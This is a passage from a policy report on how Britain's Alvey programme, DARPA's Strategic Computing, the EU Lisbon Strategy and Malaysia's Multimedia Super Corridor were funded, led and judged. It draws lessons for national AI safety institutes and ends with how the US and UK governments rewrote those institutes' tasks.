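The committee reported in November 1986 and asked for £550 million of further research, of which the government would pay £300 million, including about £135 million for Britain's share of Esprit. It also asked for projects to put the research to use, such as provably safe software for railway signals and electronic payment in shops. These would cost at least £500 million, with £125 million from the government. The committee also wanted to keep the Alvey directorate almost unchanged and to transfer some of its staff.

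The second request was a significant departure from Alvey, under which rival firms did early research together and then developed their own products separately. Bide's committee wanted suppliers and customers to develop systems together, and it expected competing customers to take part as groups. Keliher's example is the high-street banks jointly developing a system for transferring funds, and he observes that the committee was in effect asking the most free-market government in Europe to pay for a cartel. Alvey's critics could say that the programme stopped too early in development to produce anything firms could sell, but the obvious remedy was the kind of subsidy this government most disliked.

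### Fourteen months without an answer

Pattie told Keliher in March 1987 that the government would probably reply by the end of April. The Conservatives won a general election in June, and Pattie lost his post. His successor, Kenneth Clarke, announced at the Alvey conference in July that there would be no decision yet. He also repeated the view that industry should pay more as research came closer to the market. A Treasury official said that the DTI had not even submitted a proposal.

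The DTI had five secretaries of state between June 1983 and June 1988, which cannot have helped. But the same party governed throughout, under a prime minister who had never been keen on the programme. The department was also reviewing all its research spending at once, so it had few reasons to hurry. As late as 25 November 1987, Butcher could tell the Commons only that the government was "still considering" the recommendations (Hansard, 1987).

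In August 1987 GEC dropped several of its Alvey microchip projects, including one worth £8.6 million, and blamed uncertainty about what would follow the programme. But GEC may have wanted to drop them anyway, since it was also pulling out of mass-produced chips while keeping a project with military uses. In October the university researchers evaluating Alvey warned more generally that research teams were "already breaking up" and that Britain could lose a substantial part of the programme's benefits unless the government acted promptly.

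Reasonable arguments supported letting the programme end. One Alvey official told Keliher that programmes of this kind should have "a time-bomb built into them", since public bodies tend to outlive their purpose. Oakley himself said that a programme's success was no reason to keep funding it. Walker argued that if Alvey had taught firms and universities to work together, they no longer needed a subsidy to do so, and that if it hadn't, a second attempt would fail too.

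Walker's argument is neat, but it covers only the habit of collaboration and doesn't help a research group that needs ten years and has had five. Ostler argues that research is meant to reduce uncertainty, so a government defeats its own purpose if it leaves researchers unsure whether anyone will value their work in a few years. Ostler adds that Esprit, whatever its faults, never raised false hopes in this way.

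No law had fixed the length of Alvey's term or protected its directorate, and a senior DTI official called the five years "purely notional". The wait did harm as well as the eventual decision, because people with a choice of jobs do not need to stay to learn the outcome. The UK institute could face the same problem as its promised funding runs out. If the government waits until the final year to decide on its future, some of the staff it wants to keep may already have left.

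### What the government paid for instead

The government announced Alvey's successor, the Information Engineering Advanced Technology Programme, in *DTI – The Department for Enterprise*, a White Paper of January 1988. *Alvey programme*, a minister's written answer in Hansard, dates the new programme's launch to the middle of that year. Formally, there was no gap between the two programmes, but their funding differed.

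| | Public money | Average per year | What it was for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvey, 1983–88 | £200m over five years | £40m | research before the product stage | Hansard |
| Bide committee's plan | £425m over five years | £85m, or £58m without Esprit | research, Esprit and joint development of systems | Keliher |
| The actual successor, from 1988 | under £60m over three years | under £20m | research, with tighter limits on payments to firms | Ostler |

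The yearly figures are simple averages, and adjusting them for inflation would make the fall steeper. Ostler also writes that the government cut funding for collaboration within Britain by 90 per cent. Based on the totals in the same review, the cut was a little over half, so the 90 per cent figure is either a loose estimate or a narrower measure.

Officials seem to have hoped for more. In October 1987 the *New Scientist* reported that DTI staff would ask for about £150 million from their own department and £50 million from SERC, a total that would have matched Alvey's budget. The new limits on payments to companies also had an effect, and Ostler describes the take-up of DTI money in the first two years as disappointing. This could mean that firms did not need the help, as the government might have concluded, or equally that the terms were too poor to attract them.

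For larger projects, British researchers now had to look to Europe, where Esprit was a serious alternative. Of the 201 projects Esprit had started by April 1987, 145 had British partners, including 59 companies and 40 academic institutions. Some of the laboratories had come to trust each other. One British laboratory director told Keliher, laughing, that the French had become much more intelligent in the last few years.

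The government's approach was still rather inconsistent. In 1987 Britain had been the last country to hold out against the European Community's new research budget, which included the next phase of Esprit. Ministers helped cut the proposed total from £5 billion to just under £4 billion, and the dispute delayed the money by most of a year. The government then relied on that budget to fill the gap Alvey was leaving.

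In April 1988 Jeremy Bray, a Labour MP, complained that replacing Alvey with the second phase of Esprit had "left a void", because British partners in international projects no longer had support at home for applying what they learned (Hansard, 1988). Bide's committee had also worried about losing national support, since it doubted that British firms could attract good European partners without a national programme behind them. Esprit could continue much of Alvey's research, but it was a poor substitute for domestic help in applying the results.

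### Research results and commercial results

Few programmes of the period had so many evaluators. Near the start, Oakley invited two university groups, the Science Policy Research Unit (SPRU) at Sussex and PREST at Manchester, to study the programme as it ran. Two of the evaluators described this method in *Real-time evaluation and the management of mission-oriented research* (Guy and Georghiou, 1989). Real-time evaluation lets managers act on the findings while a programme is still running. One Alvey director complained that the programme was "over-evaluated".

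The government made little use of this advantage when it chose a successor. The National Audit Office's *Department of Trade and Industry* (1988), which examined whether the programme had given value for money, came out in March 1988, two months after the White Paper. *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy, 1991), the full evaluation for the DTI and the research council, appeared three years after the programme formally ended. Ministers did have the evaluators' warning of October 1987 that teams were breaking up, but by then the government had kept those teams waiting for almost a year.

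In *Look Back in Alvey*, Oakley, the programme's director, credits it with closer links between firms and universities, a pool of highly skilled technologists and new techniques in industry, but concedes that it had not yet led to many commercially successful products. He blames this largely on high interest rates, which had discouraged British firms from investing for years. On this view, no research programme could have succeeded alone, because the firms lacked the capital to turn results into products.

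Ostler is harsher. He grants that Alvey produced a "respectable body of research work" and taught people to co-operate, but finds no evidence that collaboration got new technology into use any faster. Britain had less of a microchip industry in 1990 than when Alvey began, and software engineers were no closer to a method that industry could adopt. Ostler worked in the successor directorate and saw closely what Alvey had left behind, but he had not run Alvey and did not have to defend it.

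Some of the trouble came from how the programme chose its projects rather than from interest rates. The directorate bought a new, untried GEC computer in bulk for its researchers, mainly out of patriotism, and Oakley later called the purchase "an expensive mistake". The first microchip director, Bill Fawcett, was uneasy about giving GEC and Plessey money for work they would not otherwise do. If they did not want to do it, he reasoned, either the programme or the companies had misjudged what was worthwhile. But government money would have changed nothing if it paid only for work the companies would have done anyway.

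Fawcett's dilemma is hard to escape in a programme that asks suppliers what research the state should support. Bide's committee had a partial answer, because under its plan customers would have helped choose the projects and had their own uses for the results. The government rejected most of the plan, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. A University of Warwick history of British computing policy gives the idea some support. It found that measures to spread the use of computers, whoever had made them, were relatively successful even while Britain's own computer makers declined.

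## Strategic Computing and its changes of leadership

DARPA was a permanent agency, so Strategic Computing's researchers, unlike Alvey's, were not left waiting for a successor when their programme ended. But DARPA had set out in 1983 to build intelligent machines, and by the early 1990s its main effort in computing had shifted to building very fast ones. New managers decided when this shift happened and which projects suffered, but the technical results had already made some change of this kind likely.

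### A pyramid with three applications

Robert Kahn pictured the programme as a pyramid. The bottom layer was infrastructure, such as a service that made chips to university researchers' own designs. Above it came microelectronics, and then computer architecture, which mostly meant parallel machines. The next layer was AI software for vision, speech and ordinary language, along with expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. Better chips would allow faster computers, which would run AI programs that existing machines could not, leading to machine intelligence at the top.

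Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to sell this to Congress and the armed services, and he wanted to offer them products. Kahn thought it "something of a fool's errand" to name products in advance, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Cooper got his way, and the plan promised an application to each service:

- for the army, an autonomous land vehicle that would find its own way along roads and across country
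- for the air force, a Pilot's Associate, in which five expert systems would help to plan the mission, assess threats and monitor the aircraft
- for the navy, battle management systems that would, for example, track which ships in the Pacific Fleet were ready for duty.

Roland and Shiman argue that Kahn and Cooper never reconciled their ideas. Kahn expected the research to show which applications were possible, while Cooper expected the applications to drive the research. DARPA started the research and the applications at the same time, so the companies building the applications had to begin with whatever technology they could buy.

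### The people in charge

Cooper, Kahn and Lynn Conway, who had joined DARPA to turn the two men's ideas into a working plan, all left within a few months of each other in 1985. By the end of that year the programme had spent over $100 million on 92 projects, but only a handful of the people who had planned it were still at the agency. DARPA had six directors and one acting director between 1983 and 1993. The computing office, which ran most of the programme, changed hands almost as often, as Roland and Shiman record:

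| Head of the computing office | In post | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Kahn | August 1979 to September 1985 | conceived the programme |
| Saul Amarel, an AI researcher | September 1985 to November 1987 | merged the office with the one running the land vehicle; preferred AI systems built for one task to general-purpose tools |
| Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist | November 1987 to September 1989 | cut AI and the applications; favoured parallel computers |
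| Stephen Squires (acting) | September to November 1989 | none recorded |
| Barry Boehm, a software engineer | November 1989 to June 1991 | restored money for AI; began four smaller applications |
| Office split in two | from June 1991 | Squires ran computer hardware until September 1993; Boehm ran software and AI until August 1992 |

The turnover did the most harm to plans for combining the contractors' work. In 1985 Ronald Ohlander, who managed the AI research, drafted a scheme under which one contractor in each field would combine everyone's work into a single system and deliver it for use in the application about every two years. Ohlander and Kahn both left before DARPA adopted the scheme. Amarel had little faith in it, and the managers under him followed it only in part.

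Combining the research might not have worked even without the changes of leadership. Carnegie Mellon University, which was responsible for combining the vision research, found that software written elsewhere was hard to fit in and often failed outside the laboratory where it had been tested. The university decided to write what it needed itself.

Roland and Shiman write that turnover "was itself enough to disrupt the careful orchestration" the programme required. They also conclude that no plan can connect inventions that do not exist yet, and that it is hard to see how the programme could have succeeded. If that is right, turnover explains much of the disorder but not the failure to reach machine intelligence.

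### Two rounds of cuts

Congress made the first round of cuts through a law of December 1985 that imposed automatic reductions to lower the federal deficit. President Reagan exempted missile defence, so more of the cuts fell on other military research. Between January and July 1986, the computing office's money for Strategic Computing fell from $123.5 million to $83.4 million. AI's budget for the year fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million and rose to $22.9 million the year after, while the budget for parallel computers fell from nearly $40 million to under $25 million.

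The large cuts to AI came under Schwartz, and Congress did not order them. The programme's total allocation had just recovered, from $102.3 million in 1987 to $132 million in 1988, the highest it ever reached. Roland and Shiman give these figures for what Schwartz did, counting the office's ordinary research budget as well as Strategic Computing in the first row:

| Line of research | Before | After |
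|---|---|---|
| All AI and robotics | $47m in 1987 | under $31m in 1989 |
| Expert systems | $5.2m in 1988 | $3m in 1990 |

Schwartz explained the policy by comparing swimmers with surfers. DARPA had been behaving like a swimmer, who picks a destination and struggles towards it whatever the current. Schwartz thought an agency with a modest budget should behave like a surfer and wait for a wave, meaning a technology that was already advancing and that a little money could take much further. An IBM executive had told him that the company had to spend a billion dollars a year just to keep up with the Japanese in large computers.

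He objected that computers were still too slow for AI and that its methods did not scale, so a program that handled a small problem failed on a large one, though he did not think AI was impossible. He thought the field needed new ideas, and said of a missing idea that "you can't create it by a crash program". To him, putting more money into the existing methods was like adding oarsmen to a boat in the hope of rowing to the moon.

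Schwartz was hardly a neutral judge. He had devised a key part of a parallel computer at New York University and had first dealt with DARPA when he applied to Strategic Computing for money to build the machine. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon spent half an hour showing him figures on their progress in speech, language and autonomous driving, and he told them he saw no new ideas. One of them concluded that they would have got an F whatever they did. But Edward Feigenbaum, the leading figure in expert systems, thought Schwartz had treated him fairly.

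The cuts were also selective. Schwartz gave more money to speech recognition, which was improving on standard tests, and to Carnegie Mellon's experimental vehicle. In the late 1980s he also started small programmes in machine learning and brain-inspired neural modelling. These are only weak evidence of foresight because they were so small, even though neural networks running on parallel chips now dominate AI.

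Schwartz's successor, Boehm, arrived sceptical of AI, but visits from leading researchers persuaded him that the field depended on DARPA's money, and he restored much of the funding Schwartz had cut. Craig Fields, who had supported the cuts as DARPA's deputy director for research, was by then director and approved the change.

An AI researcher protected AI funding in 1986, a designer of parallel computers then cut it, and a software engineer restored it, all within about five years. The decisions about the research changed much more than the research itself. An AI safety institute whose head can move money freely between lines of work is vulnerable to the same swings in funding for each line, even if its total budget never falls.

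### The land vehicle

The autonomous land vehicle was the programme's showpiece. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) lists its target speeds as 10 km/h on roads in 1985, rising to 80 km/h by 1990, and 5 km/h across country in 1987, rising to 10 km/h by 1989. Clint Kelly, who ran the applications, told Roland and Shiman that he had asked vision researchers what was realistic and then "added twenty percent". After the researchers protested, he settled for targets between their estimates and his.

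DARPA hired Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, in August 1984 for $10.6 million. The company put a fibreglass shell about the size of a small lorry on eight wheels and filled it with computers. A video camera photographed the road, and software searched the images for the road's edges and calculated a line of points down the middle. A second program turned the points into a path, and a third steered the vehicle along it. DARPA estimated that the finished vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second. Computers in 1983 could run only 30 to 40 million, and their weight, size and power use would have to fall at least tenfold to suit the vehicle.

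The public demonstrations went well:

| Date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | follow a fairly straight road for 1 km, driving blind for up to a quarter of it | 1,016 m in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace; 870 m of it by sight |
| November 1985 | 10 km/h on the straight, then a sharp bend, a junction and the way back, with no driving blind | passed, though the vehicle often behaved erratically |
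| June 1986 | improved road-following | went so well that Kelly repeated it for the press |
| November 1987 | reach 20 km/h and avoid obstacles | reached 20 km/h, averaged 14 and steered round plastic dustbins at up to 8 |

The vehicle performed less well between demonstrations. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and low autumn sun on polished pebbles all caused it to make mistakes. Time's *Over Hill, over Dale* reported that it mixed up shadows and logs and had trouble at intersections. The University of Maryland wrote four programs for finding the road, because no single one worked everywhere. The first sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. The second assumed flat ground, the third failed on bends, and the fourth was too slow for the vehicle's computers.

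Vision researchers in the AI layer of the pyramid were supposed to supply better software, but DARPA signed some of their contracts a year after Martin Marietta's. By then the company was too busy to try risky ideas. It ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration and chose methods that would get it through the next. Roland and Shiman call this "the tyranny of the demonstration". Carnegie Mellon wanted a vehicle for experiments, so it built its own from a Chevrolet van and called it Navlab.

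The day after the successful demonstration of November 1987, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met in Denver to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the company's work but called the programme "too much demo-driven" and said that much of the effort went into "shopping" for existing techniques. His criticism seems fair, although his university had the rival vehicle. DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for anyone who wanted it, but few did, and the test bed alone would have cost $3–4 million a year. Kelly left the agency in April 1988, and DARPA cancelled the project a few days later.

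The project became hard to defend once Schwartz had arrived and Kelly had gone, because its technical results gave little reason to expect 80 km/h by 1990 or a vision program that would work on any road. It was not ended over a missed target, since the vehicle had passed every public test. Congress did not vote to end it either, though the 1986 cuts had delayed the parallel computers it needed.

The vehicle also had no customer. The army had shown little interest, and one officer complained that it was huge, slow and white, and would make an easy target. The navy, by contrast, had helped to design its battle management system and tested it at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters. By 1987 the system did in ninety minutes what took the staff fifteen hours. Roland and Shiman conclude that an application needs the backing of the service that will use it.

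Military backing did not always bring a project into use. The air force supported the Pilot's Associate, and one of the project's two teams gave an excellent demonstration in March 1988. DARPA then told the air force to stop experimenting and deliver a finished product at low risk. The engineers fell back on conservative technology, and by the end of the 1990s no such system was in operational use.

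For an AI safety institute, the closest equivalent of the navy is an official or regulator who needs its test results to make a decision. An institute that only publishes its findings may discover, as Kelly did, that good demonstrations bring it few defenders.

Much of the knowledge from the land vehicle survived. In a report on the project's 25th-anniversary reunion, the aviation news site FlightGlobal judged the project a success and wrote that it had helped lead to later ground robots. Navlab's record supports that view. Its successor, Navlab II, used neural networks and reached 62 miles an hour (about 100 km/h) on the highway, well above the 1990 target, though some years late. In 1992 DARPA began a new programme for autonomous vehicles, this time with the army paying part of the cost.

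### From intelligent machines to fast ones

Squires had managed the work on parallel computers since the programme's early days. In 1987 he proposed a new goal, a computer that could perform a trillion operations a second. Roland and Shiman describe the proposal as Strategic Computing without AI. That year he also helped write a White House report calling for a government-wide programme in high-performance computing. The programme was meant to solve "grand challenges" in science and engineering, such as predicting the weather and designing drugs, and machine intelligence was no longer one of its aims.

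The High Performance Computing Act became law in December 1991, and the White House asked for $638 million for high-performance computing across all agencies in 1992. DARPA had already moved its parallel computers into the new programme. When it split its computing office in June 1991, it put hardware and AI under different managers, which undid the connection between them that Kahn's pyramid was supposed to make.

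DARPA never announced that it had abandoned the old aim of Strategic Computing. It published no annual report on the programme after 1988. Squires drafted a plan for a second phase in 1989, but the agency never released it, and Fields did not mention the programme by name when he testified to Congress in March 1990. The programme closed on 30 June 1993, and "only the accountants noticed". War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, later wrote of its "eventual collapse", but the end was less visible than that phrase suggests. In 1991 DARPA still had a computing office, a budget and experienced managers, so an outsider who checked only for those would have missed the change. To notice a similar change at an AI safety institute, an outsider would have to compare its tasks and how it divides its budget from year to year.

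There is a good case that DARPA managed this well. By some estimates 85 per cent of its projects fail, so it has to be quick to stop the failing ones. Expert systems had not produced the general-purpose tool the plan required, and computer vision had fallen furthest behind. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history, suggests that many of the goals were premature, in which case more patience would have achieved little. Parallel computers, by contrast, were advancing quickly. Two machines DARPA had funded broke the world speed record within two months of each other in 1991.

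Even that choice had drawbacks. In May 1993 Congress's auditors found that DARPA had overemphasised hardware while the software for such machines was still too primitive to make them useful. They also found that it had made no major purchases from rivals of its two favoured suppliers. Squires lost his job that summer, and one of the suppliers, Thinking Machines, filed for bankruptcy a year later.

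DARPA probably wasted less of what it had learned about technology than of what it had learned about management. Work on speech recognition, Navlab and the navy's planning systems continued, and in 1990 a scheduling program from the last years of Strategic Computing helped to move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. But each new head of the computing office had a different theory of how to run the research, and none left a method that the next one used. Congress never asked for an account of how the billion dollars was spent. Roland and Shiman could not find one, and Roland obtained the total, $1,000,417,775.68, only through a freedom of information request.

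DARPA did try to record the lessons. Squires's office commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, but they had a long quarrel with the agency over access and control, which may have sharpened their criticism. Squires's permanent successor, Howard Frank, then withdrew the funding because he thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash and the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it.

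## The Lisbon Strategy and goals too broad for anyone to own

The programmes of the 1980s had budgets and offices to run them. The European Union's Lisbon Strategy, which ran from 2000 to 2010, was a list of goals for fifteen governments, and by the end for twenty-seven. It missed its two main targets, for employment and research spending. Badly set goals explain this failure better than staff turnover or changed priorities do. Vagueness was part of the problem, but no government was responsible for meeting even the research target, which had a figure and a deadline.

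### A goal for 2010

A knowledge-economy drive is a government's attempt to shift a country towards industries that depend on research, skills and information technology. It usually covers schools, taxes, patents and labour law as well, because it has no single machine to build. Maria João Rodrigues, one of the Lisbon Strategy's main authors, argued in *The European Agenda for Economic and Social Development* (2003) that knowledge and innovation had become the main source of wealth. She wrote that Europe was losing ground to the United States but did not have to copy it. The British government told Parliament that the United States had 70 per cent of the world's online trade and Europe less than 20 per cent (Hansard, 2000).

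The Union's heads of government, who meet as the European Council, agreed on the strategy in Lisbon in March 2000. They wanted the Union to become "the most competitive and dynamic knowledge-based economy in the world" by 2010, with more and better jobs and greater social cohesion. According to the European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (2000), they aimed to raise the employment rate from 61 per cent to "as close as possible to 70%", and the rate for women from 51 to more than 60 per cent.

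The research target came two years later, at a summit in Barcelona. The Union was then spending 1.9 per cent of GDP on research, against 2.6 per cent in the United States and almost 3 per cent in Japan, according to figures the research commissioner, Philippe Busquin, gave Agence Europe (2002). The leaders agreed to aim for spending "approaching 3% of GDP by 2010", as the European Council's *Research and frontier technologies, education* (2002) records.

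Even this target was stated in two different ways. The leaders wanted private companies to provide two-thirds of the new investment. Six months later, the European Commission's *More Research for Europe* (2002) described the aim as two-thirds of all research spending, up from 56 per cent. Companies would have ended up funding about 60 per cent of the total under the leaders' wording and 67 per cent under the Commission's.

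### Comparison without sanctions

The Union could pass laws on trade between its members, but jobs, schools and pensions were mostly matters for national governments. The leaders adopted the "open method of coordination" for these areas. The Union had first tried it in employment policy in 1997. Under this method, the governments agree on common guidelines, a timetable and indicators for comparing their results. Each government turns the guidelines into its own targets and measures. The governments then review one another's progress, and the Commission publishes the comparisons.

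Under the open method, the only pressure on governments comes from looking bad beside their neighbours. Becker and Hishow (2005) point out in *The Lisbon Process* that the Commission can take a government to the European Court of Justice for failing to carry out a European law. By contrast, a government that missed every target under the open method would have faced nothing worse than a poor ranking.

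The method also depended on each government setting targets for itself, and the leaders were timid about this. On employment, they wrote only that member states "should consider setting national targets". The Commission later admitted that the Union-wide targets had never become a set of national ones. *Last exit to Lisbon* (Pisani-Ferry and Sapir, 2006) shows why this mattered for research. Finland was already spending 3.5 per cent of GDP on research and Malta 0.3 per cent, and neither could tell from the common target whether to spend more or less. Pisani-Ferry and Sapir also doubted that every country should aim for the same figure, because it makes sense to concentrate research where it is most productive. In the United States, research spending was more than 5 per cent of output in Massachusetts and 0.5 per cent in Louisiana.

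### How the list grew

The strategy had many goals from the start. The leaders at Lisbon also called for internet access in every school and a single European patent by the end of 2001, half as many young people leaving education early by 2010, and a common European format for CVs. The European Commission's *Commission communication for Spring Council of Barcelona* describes how the Nice summit added a social agenda in December 2000 and the Göteborg summit added an environmental dimension in 2001. By spring 2004 the Union was tracking 107 indicators, which it then cut to a shortlist of 14.

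The Lisbon Strategy had more than a hundred indicators, so almost every country could come top of something, and the comparisons lost most of their force. Gerrit Zalm, the Dutch finance minister, called the strategy a "Christmas tree with too many balls on it" in Agence Europe's *Ministers pleased about Kok report priorities in favour of growth and employment* (2004).

Becker and Hishow attribute the growth in goals to the need for agreement. Governments could all accept an objective if it was general enough or not binding. Ministers for employment, the environment and other areas also met separately, and each group pushed its own priorities. A government risked little by adding a goal, since it would not have to answer for the result.

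Changed political priorities are a weak explanation for why governments did little to carry out the Lisbon Strategy. Social Democrats led or dominated thirteen of the fifteen EU governments in 2000, so some of the early enthusiasm may have depended on who was in office. But Pisani-Ferry and Sapir found in 2006 that the goals still commanded "a wide consensus".

### The Kok review and the relaunch

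In March 2004 the European Council asked for an independent review. Wim Kok, a former Dutch prime minister, chaired the group of thirteen politicians, business leaders, trade unionists and academics that reported in November. The High Level Group's *Facing the challenge* (2004) blamed an overloaded agenda, poor coordination, conflicting priorities and a lack of political will. "Everybody is responsible and thus no one", the group wrote. Only two countries were spending more than 3 per cent of GDP on research. The open method had "fallen far short of expectations".

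Kok's group nevertheless wanted to keep the ambition and the deadline, because a later date would make the matter seem less urgent. It proposed three remedies. Each government should write a national programme and debate it in parliament. The Commission should publish an annual league table of countries on the 14 main indicators, "naming, shaming and faming" them. The Union's budget should follow the strategy's priorities, perhaps with financial rewards for countries that met their targets.

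The European Commission relaunched the strategy in February 2005 with a narrower focus on growth and jobs. In *Working together for growth and jobs* (2005), the Commission conceded that the Union and its members had "muddled" their responsibilities. Each government was now to produce one programme and one progress report, and to appoint a "Mr" or "Ms Lisbon" at government level.

According to Pisani-Ferry and Sapir, only the first of Kok's three remedies survived. The Commission rejected naming and shaming, probably because France and Germany had just secured looser EU rules on budget deficits and did not want more criticism. The member states then refused a large increase in the Union's own research budget. The Commission steered about €228 billion of regional funding for 2007 to 2013 towards growth, but in early 2010 it expected recipients to spend most of the money over the following five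 years, too late to help meet the 2010 targets.

That left the strategy dependent on national ownership, and the two economists found little of it. Only 11 of the 25 governments appointed a "Mr or Ms Lisbon" at government level to coordinate the work. Most of the others gave the job to civil servants, and three appointed nobody. Nine governments did not involve their parliaments even at committee level. The economists roughly scored each country from 0 to 12 on how far it had involved its parliament and other groups and planned a follow-up. The six largest countries averaged 4.7 and the other nineteen 6.1. The large countries' lower scores were a particular problem because the largest economies have the most influence on a European average.

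### Why it missed its targets

The European Commission's *Lisbon Strategy evaluation document* (2010) gives the results. Employment rose from 62 per cent in 2000 to 65.9 per cent in 2008, about half the way to the 70 per cent target. Women's employment reached 59.1 per cent, less than a percentage point below its target. Research spending rose from 1.82 to 1.9 per cent of GDP, about 7 per cent of the way to the target of 3 per cent.

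The recession that began in 2008 explains little of this, because the figures predate most of the job losses. The employment rate had been rising by about half a percentage point a year, and even at twice that pace for two more years it would have reached only about 68 per cent. The recession did undo some of the progress, and the Commission expected it to destroy more than seven million jobs in 2009 and 2010.

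A recession can even raise research spending as a share of GDP. GDP fell by 4 per cent in 2009, so a country that kept its research spending level would have seen that share rise. The slowdown at the start of the decade is a better excuse. Share prices collapsed soon after the Lisbon summit, and Kok's group noted that it is much harder to raise research spending when output is stagnant and budgets are tight.

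Other critics, such as Hoepker in a thesis on the strategy's successor, argue that Lisbon failed mainly because it relied on voluntary cooperation. This is partly right, but the Union also struggled where it could legislate. The single patent was clearly defined and due by 2001, and the member states had still not agreed on it in 2010. By contrast, a plan for new financial services laws produced them by its 2005 deadline. Both required governments to agree, and governments then had to apply the laws that were passed. By 2004 only five countries had exceeded the target for writing single-market laws into national law. Stronger powers would have helped, but the strategy would still have depended on governments' support.

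The design of the research target seems to have mattered more. Between 2000 and 2007, twenty member states raised the share of their government budgets spent on research, so most governments had acted on the part they controlled. Total research spending barely moved as a share of GDP because companies paid for more than half of it and no minister could order them to spend more. If the leaders had set a separate target for the public third, about 1 per cent of GDP, each finance minister would have been responsible for a figure. The leaders could then have judged their efforts to attract private research separately, for example by whether they had agreed on the patent.

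So vagueness mainly harmed the overall strategy, because it let the list of goals grow until nobody could set priorities. The bigger problems with the 3 per cent target were that nobody was responsible for meeting it and that it depended on companies that had not agreed to it.

### The case for peer comparison

The Commission argues that the strategy changed what governments did even though it missed its targets. By 2010 more than half of the member states had introduced innovation vouchers, which small firms can spend on outside research or advice. Eighteen had set up a single office where people could register a new business, and the average time to start a private company had fallen to eight days. Some governments also used the Lisbon name to justify reforms that were unpopular at home.

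In assessing its own strategy, the Commission conceded that most governments had used the open method as "a reporting device". It also could not always show that Lisbon had caused the reforms or that the reforms had created the jobs. But it observed that governments learned more from each other when the objective was clear and measurable, such as setting up a business in a week, and when both technical experts and politicians took part.

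Pisani-Ferry and Sapir suggest why comparing countries might help with some goals and not others. A country that copies a neighbour's successful labour reform keeps most of the benefit, so good information may be enough to persuade it. But other countries can use the results of research without paying for it, so each government has a reason to leave the spending to its neighbours, and the remedy is joint action. This fits what happened, as employment rose halfway to its target and research spending hardly moved. The fit may be partly luck, because employment also rises and falls with the business cycle.

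The same distinction probably applies to the international network of AI safety institutes. An institute that copies another's testing methods benefits immediately, so no sanctions are needed. Comparison with other countries is less likely to persuade a government to pay for expensive safety research that every other country can use for free.

### Malaysia's Multimedia Super Corridor

Malaysia tried a knowledge-economy drive under a single government. In 1991 its prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, announced that the country should be fully developed by 2020. The Multimedia Super Corridor, launched in 1996, was part of that plan. A timeline from MSC Malaysia describes a zone 15 kilometres wide and 50 long, running from the centre of Kuala Lumpur to the international airport. The government planned seven "flagship" uses of technology there, including electronic government, remote medical care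 and "smart schools".

MIDA's *Other Services*, an official guide for investors, gives the corridor's purpose as speeding up the growth of the digital economy, a goal about as broad as any the Europeans agreed on. But the government turned it into ten guarantees to companies that qualified. Deloitte's *MY Digital Status to replace MSC Status* lists the current versions, which include good infrastructure, freedom to hire foreign specialists and raise money abroad, exemption from local ownership rules, and either income tax relief or an investment allowance. The government also set up one agency to deal with the companies, so a firm that could not get work permits for its engineers knew whom to complain to, unlike a European researcher waiting for the 3 per cent target to be met.

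Companies also had obligations, and they still have to apply and meet conditions to receive the benefits, according to MDEC's *Bill of Guarantees Explanatory Notes* (2025). The agency, now called MDEC, has outlasted the corridor. In July 2022 the government replaced the 26-year-old scheme with Malaysia Digital and made MDEC one of its two lead agencies, according to Skrine's *Malaysia Digital replaces Multimedia Super Corridor*. Christopher & Lee Ong's *New Malaysia Digital Tax Incentive for Technology Investments in Malaysia* (2024) describes a tax incentive introduced for the new scheme in 2024 as "outcome-based".

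The corridor had attracted RM486 billion of investment by December 2022, according to LHAG's *Empowering the Digital Future* (2024), a law firm's guide to the tax rules. That is an average of almost RM19 billion a year, but the figure is hard to interpret. Some of the companies would have invested in Malaysia anyway, the tax relief cost the government revenue, and a running total of investment can only go up. Malaysia's record is better evidence that a government can keep a scheme going for 26 years than that the scheme changed the economy.

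### Four questions to ask of a goal

The European and Malaysian cases suggest a simple test for any public goal, which is whether it has a measure, a date, an owner and a consequence. The test is this report's own.

Supporters and critics should both accept that the measure shows whether the goal has been met. The owner should be a person or body that can do most of what the goal requires and has to answer for the result. A consequence is anything that changes for the owner if the goal has not been met by the date, such as a smaller budget or a court case.

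| Goal | Measure | Date | Owner | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon: most competitive economy in the world | over 100 indicators, none of them decisive | 2010 | none | none |
| Lisbon: research spending | 3% of GDP | 2010 | none | a poor ranking at most |
| Lisbon: employment | 70% of working-age people | 2010 | none, as national targets were optional | a poor ranking at most |
| Multimedia Super Corridor | investment attracted | 2020, for the wider national plan | one agency | for companies only, which had to meet conditions |
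| Japan's Fifth Generation | inferences per second | end of the project | ICOT | budget for the next phase depended on results |

A goal can pass on all four counts and still be a poor one, as ICOT's speed target probably was.

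## How governments have rewritten the institutes' tasks

Changed political priorities explain much of what has happened to the institutes' tasks since 2023, though they explain little about the Fifth Generation project or the Lisbon Strategy. Neither the American nor the British government needed its legislature's consent to change its institute's tasks. The Trump administration told the US institute, which studied the risks of AI, to promote American companies as well, then reportedly stopped it from publishing its tests of frontier models. British ministers renamed the UK institute and dropped one research subject, but most of the research continued.

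### The American institute's new tasks

President Biden signed an executive order on safe AI on 30 October 2023, and two days later the Commerce Department announced the US institute to help carry it out. The department gave it three main jobs: to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, to develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and to provide test environments where researchers could study emerging risks and known harms.

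Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he signed a new order to "reverse harmful Biden Administration AI policies" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The institute survived because the Commerce Department had set it up under the department's own powers, but the revocation removed the instructions behind its work.

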